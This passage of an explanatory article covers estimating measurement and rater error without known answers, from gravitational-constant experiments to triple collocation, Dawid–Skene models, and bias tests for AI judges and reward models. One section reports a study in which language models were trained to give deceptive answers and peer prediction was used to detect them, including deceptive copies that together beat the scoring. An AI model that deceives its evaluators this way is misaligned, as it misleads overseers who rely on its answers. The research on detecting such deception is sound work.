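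Nobody can now prove that this happened in each laboratory. The stated uncertainty of the 1935 result was also part of the problem. Birge had separated its readings into "good" and "bad" and based the ± 6 on the good ones. According to Isaac, the spread of all the readings was 13.3, which would have made the eventual correction much less surprising. Birge was also hardly a neutral reviewer in 1942, because he had already suggested 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from early data from the 1935 experiment.

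During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by timing radio signals found that the official speed of light produced consistent errors in distance. In 1949 Carl Aslakson, who was improving an American radar system for surveying, compared its distances with ground surveys and used the differences to calculate a speed of 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service had independently analyzed the same mismatch, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s. By 1950 another experiment had reached an uncertainty of 0.25 km/s, small enough to rule out the old value.

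### A number in an envelope

Blinding removes the temptation Birge described, because investigators who can't see their result can't stop looking for errors when it seems right. Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used blinding when he repeated the French measurement of G. According to NIST, his colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the experiment's masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Since G is calculated from the masses, the team could analyze its data without knowing what value of G they implied. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realized that the analysis still left out an effect of air pressure. An investigator who had already seen a satisfactory result might not have looked for it.

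The team used the same balance as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which had shipped it from near Paris to Maryland. Four metal cylinders stand on a rotating carousel. Inside it, four smaller cylinders sit on a disk hung from a copper-beryllium strip about as thick as a human hair. The outer cylinders attract the inner ones, which turns the disk and twists the strip.

The team measured this force in two ways. In the free mode, it let the disk turn and measured the angle. In the servo mode, it kept the disk still by applying a voltage to electrodes beside the inner cylinders, which produced an electric force that canceled the pull of gravity. The voltage gave a separate estimate of G. The team also ran the experiment with both copper and sapphire masses, in case the material mattered.

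Schlamminger opened the envelope during a conference talk in July 2024. After two more years of analysis, the team published a value of 6.67387, which NIST describes as 0.0235% below the French result. The gap is 0.025% when measured against the corrected French value of 6.67554. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the new uncertainty as 0.00038, so the gap is about four times the two experiments' combined uncertainty. The analysis during those two years was not blind, but the result still did not match the French one.

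NIST's publication database has a different abstract for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026), probably from an earlier draft, that gives a value of 6.67366 ± 0.00020. The team's uncertainty is larger than the French one because it includes the scatter among the team's own datasets, according to a passage from the published paper quoted in Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026). That fits an uncertainty of 0.00038 better than 0.00020.

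The scatter is considerable. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but the four values that Kumar takes from the paper are not:

| Masses | Free mode | Servo mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 |
| Sapphire | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 |

In servo mode, the copper and sapphire results differ by 0.015%, more than half the gap between the NIST and French results. Kumar finds a Q of 25 on 3 degrees of freedom for the four values, so there was dark uncertainty even with one balance in one laboratory. The stated uncertainties were too small by a factor of about 2.9, close to the 3.0 for the earlier experiments excluding the French one.

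The free mode reads higher than the servo mode by 57 parts per million for copper and 150 for sapphire, and the unequal gaps give a clue to the cause. Kumar shows that a small constant twisting force in one of the modes, like the scale that always reads 30 g high, would have roughly this effect. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper, so its gravitational pull is weaker and the same extra force distorts the measurement more. A percentage error would have shifted both materials' values equally. The comparison cannot show which mode would contain the extra force, and Kumar's calculation treats the measurements as independent although they share equipment. Varying the distance between the masses would test the explanation, because it would change the gravitational pull but not a constant extra force.

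### What a shared balance can test

The French group had also used both modes, and their results agreed. The results from the group's first balance, published in 2001, and its second, published in 2013, also agreed. Yet the conference abstract *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance* notes that both were well above the values from other laboratories. Agreement between two modes is good evidence against errors peculiar to one of them, such as a wrong voltage, but it does little to rule out errors in what they share, such as the masses and the distances between them.

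The NIST team repeated the French experiment with the same balance and got a much lower value. If a permanent flaw in the balance had made the French value too high, the team should have reproduced most of the error. The lower value points to something that differed between the two experiments, and there are many candidates. Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the team replaced the disk and rewrote the control software. The team also worked in a different building with its own temperature and air pressure.

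One of these candidates is a previously undescribed force that arises when small temperature differences act on the gas left in the vacuum chamber, causing it to twist the balance slightly. In The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, Schlamminger says this force is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The French laboratory's temperature differences are not known well enough to settle the matter.

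Comparing instruments that work on different principles tests for more of the possible errors at once. The Zürich group measured the gravitational constant, G, with a beam balance, which compares weights instead of measuring a twist as a torsion balance does. Physics Today's *Beam balance helps settle down measurement of the gravitational constant* notes that an early Zürich result was only about half as precise as the best torsion-balance result, from the University of Washington, but was free of errors peculiar to torsion balances. The final Zürich value differs from the Washington value by less than a tenth of either's stated uncertainty. This is better evidence that the values are accurate than equally close agreement between two modes of one balance would be, although measurements of the speed of light show that using different equipment does not guarantee independent errors.

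### Estimating three instruments' errors without the truth

When instruments measure a single constant, comparing their results can show that at least one is wrong, but not which. If three instruments measure many of the same items, comparing them can be enough to estimate the size of each instrument's errors, even if nobody knows any of the true values. Meteorologists call this method triple collocation. The Dutch meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 for ocean winds, which buoys, satellites and weather models all estimate.

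Suppose that three instruments measure the wind at the same thousand times and places. For each item, with true wind t,

x₁ = t + b₁ + e₁

x₂ = t + b₂ + e₂

x₃ = t + b₃ + e₃

Here b is an instrument's constant offset and e is the rest of its error, which varies from item to item and averages zero. The first step is to remove the offsets by shifting the readings of instruments 2 and 3 until all three have the same average. The differences between instruments then contain only errors, because the true wind cancels:

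x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂

x₁ − x₃ = e₁ − e₃

The average squared difference between two instruments over all items equals the sum of their error variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). With only two instruments, we can't tell how much of that sum comes from each. For example, the typical difference of 2.71 m/s between ERA5 and weather stations in northern Norway corresponds to a sum of about 7.3 m²/s², which could be divided between the two in any way.

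A third instrument makes it possible to multiply two different differences:

(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃) = e₁² − e₁e₃ − e₁e₂ + e₂e₃

If the errors are independent, each of the last three products averages zero, because a positive error in one instrument is equally likely to come with a positive or a negative error in another. This leaves the average of e₁², which is the error variance of instrument 1. Swapping the instrument labels gives the error variances of the other two. For example, if the average squared differences are 3 between instruments 1 and 2, 4 between 1 and 3, and 5 between 2 and 3, the error variances are 1, 2 and 3.

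Comparing instruments can reveal constant offsets only relative to a reference. If winds average 8.0 m/s from the buoys, 8.4 from the satellite and 7.9 from the model, the satellite reads 0.4 m/s higher than the buoys, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that difference is error in either one. Someone has to choose a reference, and if it is wrong, calibrating the others to it gives them the same error. This also applies to an instrument that reads a fixed percentage too high. A fuller version of the method can estimate that percentage from how strongly the readings vary together, but only relative to a reference.

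### When the best instrument looks worst

The calculation assumes that the instruments' errors are independent. Suppose each instrument has its own error with a variance of 1, and instruments 2 and 3 also share an error s with a variance of 4. The product e₂e₃ then averages 4 instead of zero because it contains s², so the estimate for instrument 1 is 1 + 4 = 5. The estimate for instrument 2 is only 1, because one of its two factors is the difference between instruments 2 and 3, in which s cancels.

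| Instrument | True error variance | Estimated error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

The method has ranked the instruments exactly backward. In effect, it has counted the shared error as part of the true wind, and the absence of that error from instrument 1 as a mistake by instrument 1. More data would only make the wrong estimates more precise, because the three comparisons provide three numbers and there are at least four unknowns once a shared error is possible.

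ERA5 covers the whole globe, but it is not an independent third source because buoy reports and satellite winds went into it. If a satellite reads too high in heavy rain and its readings have raised ERA5's values, the two share part of that error, and an accurate buoy will look worse than it is. Testing a satellite this way therefore requires a third source that does not include its data.

Data sources can also share errors without exchanging data. A buoy measures one spot, while a satellite and a weather model average over many kilometers. A local gust that the buoy records correctly is missing from the other two, so the calculation counts it as the buoy's error.

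### From instruments to raters

Raters meet one of triple collocation's requirements by providing several readings for each of many items. The method can also detect some systematic errors in ratings, because a bias that varies from item to item becomes part of the error term e. Suppose three people grade essays, each making independent errors with a variance of 1. If one also gives extra points for length, and these points have a variance of 1, that grader's estimated error variance rises to 2 while the others' stay at 1. If two graders reward length this way, the third grader's estimate is 2, so the third looks the least accurate. If all three do, every estimate is 1 and the method can't detect the bias.

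Combining two similar AI judges with a person is risky for this reason. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading judges. Suppose two judges' scores had errors with that correlation, the person's errors were independent of theirs, and all three had a true error variance of 1. The estimated error variances would be 0.44 for each judge and 1.56 for the person. A developer who trusted these estimates would give the person the least weight, although the person is just as accurate and is the only one whose errors are independent. For code, a better combination would be a judge that reads the program, a set of tests that runs it and a person who uses it, because they are likely to miss different faults.

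The test for dark uncertainty is harder to apply to raters because, unlike laboratories, they usually don't state how large they think their errors are. Developers can estimate a rater's noise by having the rater score the same items again after a delay, and then check whether different raters disagree by more than this noise would explain. But extra disagreement between laboratories suggests a mistake because G should be the same everywhere, whereas raters may have different standards.

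Blinding transfers more easily. Seeing GPT-4's answer first may have swayed the participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues. Developers could have raters record their own judgment before they see any other. Developers can also fall into the habit that Birge described. If they recheck only the labels that contradict a trusted model, they will correct the mistakes that the model doesn't make and leave the ones that it does. Also rechecking a random sample, without showing reviewers the original label or the model's answer, could reveal the mistakes that the labels and the model share.

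Triple collocation also assumes that the size and direction of an error do not depend on the true value. That can be roughly true of scores on a long scale, but it cannot be true of yes/no labels, because a wrong "no" can occur only when the right answer is "yes". These labels need a version of the method that gives each rater separate error rates for the two answers.

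## Can labelers' error rates be estimated when no correct answers are known?

For yes/no labels, the latent class model is the counterpart of triple collocation. It treats each item's correct label as hidden (latent) and estimates it together with every labeler's error rates. The model requires enough labelers with independent errors, and the errors of AI judges are often not independent.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known model for estimating error rates without correct answers, which they developed for errors in patient records. For each true label, the model gives each labeler a probability of recording each possible answer. With yes/no labels, these probabilities reduce to a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each labeler. Dawid and Skene tried the model on five anesthetists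 who had rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

If we knew the correct labels, we could count each labeler's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate how likely each label is to be correct. Since we know neither, the method alternates between the two:

1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the share of "yes" items and each labeler's error rates.
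3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item's correct label is "yes".
4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an item with a probability of 0.9 counts as nine tenths of a "yes" and one tenth of a "no". Then repeat step 3, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization (EM). Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

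### Three radiologists and 1,692 X-rays

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give data small enough to work through by hand. Three radiologists independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The last column shows the result of one round of the procedure.

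| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men | Probability of thickening after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 34 | 99.97% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12 | 90% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 11 | 90% |
| Yes | No | No | 23 | 10% |
| No | No | Yes | 21 | 10% |
| No | Yes | No | 59 | 2% |
| No | No | No | 1,513 | 0.03% |

By majority vote, 76 men (4.5%) have thickening. Reader 1 said "no" for 11 of them, a false-negative rate of 14.5%, and "yes" for 23 of the other 1,616, a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Measured against the same majority vote, reader 2's false-negative and false-positive rates are 25% and 3.7%, and reader 3's are 15.8% and 1.3%.

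Now take the 11 men for whom only reader 1 said "no". The probability of thickening together with these three answers is the base rate times the chance of each answer:

thickening: 0.045 × 0.145 × 0.75 × 0.842 = 0.0041

no thickening: 0.955 × 0.986 × 0.037 × 0.013 = 0.00045

The first number is 90% of the total, so these men have a 90% chance of having thickening. The chance is 98% for the 19 men for whom only reader 2 said "no". Reader 2 misses more cases, so a "no" from that reader is weaker evidence that thickening is absent.

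Adding up the probabilities for all 1,692 men gives 79.7 expected cases instead of 76, and recounting the errors raises every reader's false-negative rate.

| | Majority vote | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with thickening | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Cases missed by reader 1 | 14.5% | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| Cases missed by reader 2 | 25.0% | 29.7% | 35.6% |
| Cases missed by reader 3 | 15.8% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

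Majority voting overstates the readers' accuracy because, when two of them miss a case, it counts both misses as correct and the one right answer as a false alarm. The final estimates are imprecise because only about 90 of the men had thickening. The estimate of 35.6% for Reader 2 has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

Reader 2 also has the highest false-positive rate, 3.5% against about 1% for the others. Walter and Irwig warn that reader 2 is not necessarily less skilled. Reader 2 may have used different criteria, or readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes, which would make reader 2 look worst for not sharing them.

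### How many labelers are enough?

With R labelers, the model has two error rates for each labeler and one base rate, for a total of 2R + 1 unknowns. The data are the shares of items with each pattern of answers. There are 2^R patterns, but their shares must add up to 100%, so only 2^R − 1 of the shares are independent.

| Labelers | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
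| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two labelers are not enough to estimate error rates from their answers alone. Suppose each labels half of a set of emails as spam, and they agree on 82% of the emails. If half the emails really are spam, each labeler could be wrong 10% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other wrong 18% of the time. Each combination of answers would be just as common in either case.

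One way to estimate two labelers' error rates without known answers is to assume that one of them makes no errors. If that labeler does make errors, the calculation attributes them to the other. For example, a developer who scores an AI judge against flawed human labels overstates the judge's error rate if the judge and the humans make their mistakes independently.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates without a perfect labeler. They apply the same two tests to two populations with different base rates of disease. Each population supplies three frequencies, making six. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two base rates.

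Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis. It estimated false-negative rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. Laboratory cultures had confirmed the disease in 362 patients, of whom Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

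This is a fairly demanding check because both tests rely on a skin reaction on the arm, so they could easily miss the same people. If they often had, the model would have underestimated the false-negative rates, and the cultures would have shown higher ones.

A developer with two AI judges could try the same method on answers from a weak model and a strong one. But the judges' error rates would probably differ between the two sets of answers, because a strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot.

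Even with enough frequencies, every solution has a mirror image with "yes" and "no" swapped. In the mirror image for the X-rays, 94.6% of the men have thickening and the radiologists are nearly always wrong. It fits the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the labelers are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to panels of AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote. That choice would be wrong for a set of trick questions that most of the judges get wrong.

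### When labelers share a mistake

All these calculations assume that labelers' errors are independent among items with the same correct label. If an X-ray shows thickening, learning that reader 1 missed it should not change the chance that reader 2 missed it too. Borderline cases and persuasive wrong answers violate this assumption because all labelers are more likely to misjudge them.

Suppose three raters judge 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, 300 are plainly wrong and 100 are wrong but persuasive. Each rater accepts 90% of the right answers, 90% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the plainly wrong ones. The ratings then look as if there were only two kinds of answer, so fitting the model gives 700 good answers and 300 bad ones.

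| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the set | 60% | 70% |
| Right answers that each rater rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that each rater accepts | 30% | 10% |

All three raters accept about 511 of the answers. About 73 of these (14%) are wrong, but the model's estimate is 0.06%. The model fits the data perfectly, so no test of fit can reveal the underestimate.

If only some of the raters share errors, the model usually fits less well, but the misfit can point to the wrong raters. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, of which tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same patients. They ran 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of error rates, sample sizes and other settings. The model's estimates of the share of cases that tests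 1 and 2 detect were too high by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for these two tests contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and only about 5% in the largest samples, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Common checks detected some misfit in 65–74% of the datasets. But they flagged the pair that shared errors in only 10–12%, and flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 50–65%. In one set of simulations, all four tests were 90% accurate, so two independent tests agreed on 82% of patients, while tests 1 and 2, which shared errors, agreed on 87%. The model can fit that extra agreement only by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. It then predicts 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, less than the actual 82%, so the checks flag that pair instead. The checks worked well mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate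 than the pair that shared errors.

AI judges make correlated errors, which violates the same assumption. Hossain and colleagues point out that these judges share pretraining data, model families and later training.

### Asking one model ten times

A developer with a single AI judge could ask it the same question several times and treat the answers as if they came from separate labelers. Zhang and Martinez (2025) propose this in *From Stochasticity to Signal* for tasks such as finding dissatisfied customers in call transcripts. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same judge might answer "yes, no, yes, yes, no" about one transcript.

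If the repeats are independent, the only unknowns are the base rate and the judge's two error rates. With three repeats, an item can receive zero, one, two or three "yes" verdicts. The shares of items with each count give three independent frequencies, which are enough to estimate the three unknowns if J (1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate) is above zero.

But a judge that accepts a persuasive wrong answer once will probably accept it again. Zhang and Martinez therefore use a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of a "yes". Among wrong answers, these probabilities vary around the judge's false-positive rate, and among right answers they vary around 1 minus its false-negative rate. A fourth unknown, the correlation ρ, sets how much they vary. When ρ is 0, all wrong answers are equally likely to fool the judge, and the repeats are independent.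 When ρ is close to 1, the judge gives nearly every item the same verdict each time, so ten repeats contain little more information than one.

Three repeats cannot determine four unknowns. Four repeats supply four frequencies, but Zhang and Martinez show that even these can leave two solutions:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the set | 50% | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 38% |
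| False-negative rate | 10% | 5% |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both solutions predict the same distribution of counts over four repeats. Zhang and Martinez prove that with five or more repeats the solution is unique for almost all parameter values, again provided that J is above zero.

The model was tested on 250 human-labeled items from VerifyBench and its harder version, which are benchmarks for judging whether answers to problems are correct. Seven open models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters judged each item ten times under each of three prompts, which made 52,500 judgments. On the standard items, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten repeated judgments gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

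The researchers compared the model with a simpler one that treats repeats as independent. Each model made estimates for 21 combinations of judge and prompt on each version of the benchmark.

| | Repeats treated as independent | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals that contained the false-positive rate, standard items | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| The same, hard items | 0 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Average width of the interval, standard items | 4 points | 53 points |
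| The same, hard items | 6 points | 38 points |

The simpler model estimates low error rates for consistent judges, even when they are consistently wrong. When a judge nearly always repeats its verdict, most counts are 0 or 10, and the model fits these counts with error rates near zero. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations, by a median of 31 percentage points.

The beta-binomial model's intervals are much more reliable, but an interval 53 points wide, such as 10% to 63%, gives little information about how good a judge is. The model also underestimates error rates when ρ is high. In simulations with ten repeats and error rates that summed to 25%, it estimated the sum at about 23% when ρ was 0.5, but only 6% when ρ was 0.9. With the benchmark's own prompt, six of the seven judges had a ρ above 0.7 on the standard items.

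The model's average AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.96 when J was above 0.8, but 0.48 when J was below 0.2 (0.5 is chance). In seven combinations J was zero or negative, meaning the judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. All seven involved hard items that the judges had to assess without a reference answer, and the model ranked the answers worse than chance. Developers cannot tell from the verdicts alone that J is negative, so Zhang and Martinez advise them to estimate it from a small labeled sample first.

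The tests cover one type of task and no proprietary models, so ρ could be lower elsewhere. But a lower ρ would not help with wrong answers that the judge accepts on every repeat, if the judge treats them just as it treats right answers.

### Paying labelers to predict one another

A latent class model cannot make careless or dishonest labelers try harder. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, gives them a reason to report what they think, even though nobody can check the answers. It pays a labeler according to how much their report helps to predict someone else's:

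score = log(probability of the other report, given yours) − log(probability of the other report)

Suppose that half of a set of emails are spam and that labelers judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. If you think an email is spam, there is a 68% chance that another labeler does too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50% for an email you know nothing about. Your score is therefore log(0.68/0.50), or +0.31, if the other labeler gives the same answer as you, and log(0.32/0.50), or −0.45, if not. If the other labelers are honest, your average score depends on what you do:

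| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what you think | +0.07 |
| Always say "spam" | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite of what you think | −0.21 |

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no labeler gains by answering dishonestly while the others answer honestly. Paying labelers simply for agreeing would not work as well. If 95% of the emails were genuine, the labelers could all earn the full payment by answering "genuine" without reading anything. Under peer prediction, once everyone did this, a report of "genuine" would no longer help predict the next report and would earn nothing.

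But the score depends only on reports and their probabilities, so it rewards honest reports even when they are wrong. If every labeler mistakes a fake bank email for a genuine one, they all honestly report "genuine" and score 0.31. A labeler who recognizes the fake and expects the others to miss it would lose 0.45 by saying so and gain 0.31 by reporting "genuine". In this example, honesty is the better strategy only if labelers have no better clue to the others' answers than their own opinion of the email.

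*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models that answer in full paragraphs. Several participant models answer a question, and a separate model, the "expert", estimates how probable each answer is. An answer scores well if reading it leads the expert to rate the other participants' answers as more probable. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, so the researchers expect a well-informed answer to score well even when the others are wrong, which gives paragraphs an advantage over yes/no labels.

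Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, hiding the correct answers from the method. They trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

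The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. This fits the theory, because the four participants were copies of one model and would share most of their mistakes. Peer prediction could recover knowledge that the deceptive model was hiding, but it could hardly correct mistakes that all the copies shared.

Small experts often worked better than large ones at telling honest from deceptive answers. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how experts make predictions: a capable expert can predict an answer by solving the problem itself, while a weak one depends on the other participants' answers, so misleading answers hurt its predictions more. A model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction also worked against a model that was never instructed to deceive but had learned to mislead people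 during ordinary RLHF.

Scores tracked honesty better than they tracked correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers with a capable judge may therefore do better to ask it for verdicts directly, especially outside mathematics and science.

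The proof that honest answers score higher covers a participant who lies alone, but not several who lie in the same way. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants were copies of one model instructed to deceive. They did not communicate, but their false answers were similar enough to help predict one another.

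## Which deliberate changes to the input or the procedure expose a bias?

A developer who has no correct answers can still test a rater by changing something that should not affect the correct answer. If the readings then shift consistently, the shift is bias. Suppose a bag of flour reads 1,030 g at the center of a scale's pan and 1,045 g at the edge, every time. The flour weighs the same in both places, so at least one of the readings is wrong, whatever the true weight is. With t for the true value and b₁ and b₂ for the bias before and after the change, the average shift is

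(t + b₂) − (t + b₁) = b₂ − b₁

The true value cancels, so the tester doesn't need to know it. The proof that readings alone cannot separate truth from bias still holds, but the tester also knows, from outside the readings, that the change does not affect t. Any bias that is the same before and after the change also cancels. For example, moving the bag would not reveal a 30 g error that is present at both positions on the scale.

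Noise can also change a reading, so the tester needs many items and has to know how often readings change when the input and procedure stay the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) warns that a common measure for AI judges, the share of verdicts that stay the same after a deliberate change, mixes the effects of bias and chance and overrates judges that simply repeat themselves.

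### Swapping the order of two answers

Suppose an AI judge gives answer A a lead of θ points over answer B, and adds κ points to whichever answer it sees first. In the Bradley–Terry model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals A's total lead:

A first: log-odds = θ + κ

A second: log-odds = θ − κ

The preference θ is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the position bias κ is half their difference. If the judge chooses A 82% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.52 and 0. Both θ and κ are 0.76, and without position bias the judge would choose A 68% of the time. A developer who tried only the first order could not distinguish this judge from an unbiased one with a strong preference for A. Zhang and colleagues prove an equivalent result for BayesJudge and show that it still holds if the judge can declare a tie. Statisticians worked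 on such order effects long before AI judges, and *DIAL* (2026) cites a model from 1977.

Most judges report only a verdict, so developers swap the order of the two answers and count how often a judge contradicts itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains why this count can mislead. A judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer with probability p contradicts itself in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q contradicts itself in q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is at least 50%. A rate well above 50% therefore rules out noise as the only cause, but a rate of 30% could come from noise or from a milder position bias.

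The direction of the contradictions helps to distinguish noise from position bias. When each pair is judged in both orders, noise makes a judge choose whichever answer comes first both times about as often as whichever comes second both times. If a judge picks the first answer twice in 90 pairs and the second answer twice in only 30, position is affecting its verdicts.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias appears mostly when the two answers are close in quality. This follows from the formula, because a position bonus of 0.76 outweighs a lead of 0.5 points but not a lead of 3. A judge can therefore look much more biased on one dataset than on another, which may partly explain why published results conflict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 78.7% of pairs on one dataset and GPT-5.2 in 55.6%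 on another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by anywhere from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Developers are better off running the swap on their own answers than relying on a judge's reputation.

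Averaging verdicts over both orders of the answers takes twice as many judgments and corrects only position bias. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both orders with five judges that favored elaboration, the ranking found 61% of the best answers, the same as without swapping the order.

### Writing the same content at two lengths

To expose a preference for elaboration, Xu and colleagues wrote the same content twice. Each answer consisted of six statements, and the longer version added an empty clause to each one. If θ is the quality of the content and c is the judge's bonus for elaboration, the longer version's lead, leaving order aside, is

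(θ + c) − θ = c

In ordinary comparisons, the model can offset a lower length bonus by raising the estimated quality of every long answer. It can't do that here because the long and short versions share one quality estimate, so raising it for the long version raises it for the short one too.

The researchers collected verdicts from four open models and fitted them twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with a shared quality for both versions of the same content. They then varied c within one point of its best estimate, refitted everything else each time, and recorded how much the log-likelihood changed.

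| Contents, each in two versions | Change with separate qualities (nats) | Change with shared quality (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

A nat is a unit on the natural-logarithm scale, so a difference of one nat means one value of c makes the recorded verdicts 2.7 times as probable as another. A difference of 172.7 nats is a factor of about 10⁷⁵, and a difference of zero means every value of c fits equally well. These differences measure how precisely the verdicts determine the bias, not its size. If the log-likelihood is roughly parabolic, 172.7 nats corresponds to a standard error of about 0.05 points on c, and 10.8 nats to about 0.2. The factor of 10⁷⁵ also assumes the model is right, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The contrast between the columns is still decisive, because both fits used the same verdicts.

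A simpler probe, which compares pairs that differ only in format, shows the direction of a bias but not its size. GPT-4o-mini chose the formatted version in every such pair, just as it always chose the elaborated version of equal content. But a judge that always gives the same verdict can score 100% even if its preference is tiny. The paired design can estimate the size because it also compares different contents, which shows how much better the content must be to outweigh the extra clauses.

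### Rewriting an answer and tracking the reward

Developers cannot assemble every answer from prepared statements, so they often ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used such rewrites to test a public reward model trained on Anthropic-HH and other data. They first had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts for 19 features and used regression to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with a higher reward. Other features being equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, and eloquent texts scored 0.81 points higher. Such an estimate for eloquence can include the effect of something else that tends to accompany it.

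They therefore had a small Mistral model change the tone of a random 1% of the comparisons, or about 1,600, while keeping the meaning. The reward model had agreed with the human choice in 74% of the original comparisons, and it agreed in 71% of the rewritten ones. Chance could account for a point or two of that drop. Of the five features the researchers tracked, only positive sentiment clearly mattered. When the human-preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the other answer rose by 13%. When the rejected answer became more positive, they rose by 12%. (The paper's text says "chosen" in both cases, but its notation shows that the second figure is for the rejected answer.)

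To check for side effects, Revel and colleagues measured how similar each rewritten text was to the original and analyzed only cases in which the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had stayed the same. Neither check would catch a small loss of clarity or a corrected spelling mistake. The rewriting also changed tone in general, and the researchers identified afterward which feature was associated with the lost agreement. The evidence about sentiment is therefore weaker than it would be if the rewriting had targeted sentiment alone.

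Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many side effects, which is to rewrite twice. They tested it on film reviews with a feature that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They scrambled the spelling of some words in reviews that did, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, although nobody had asked it to. One review scored as follows:

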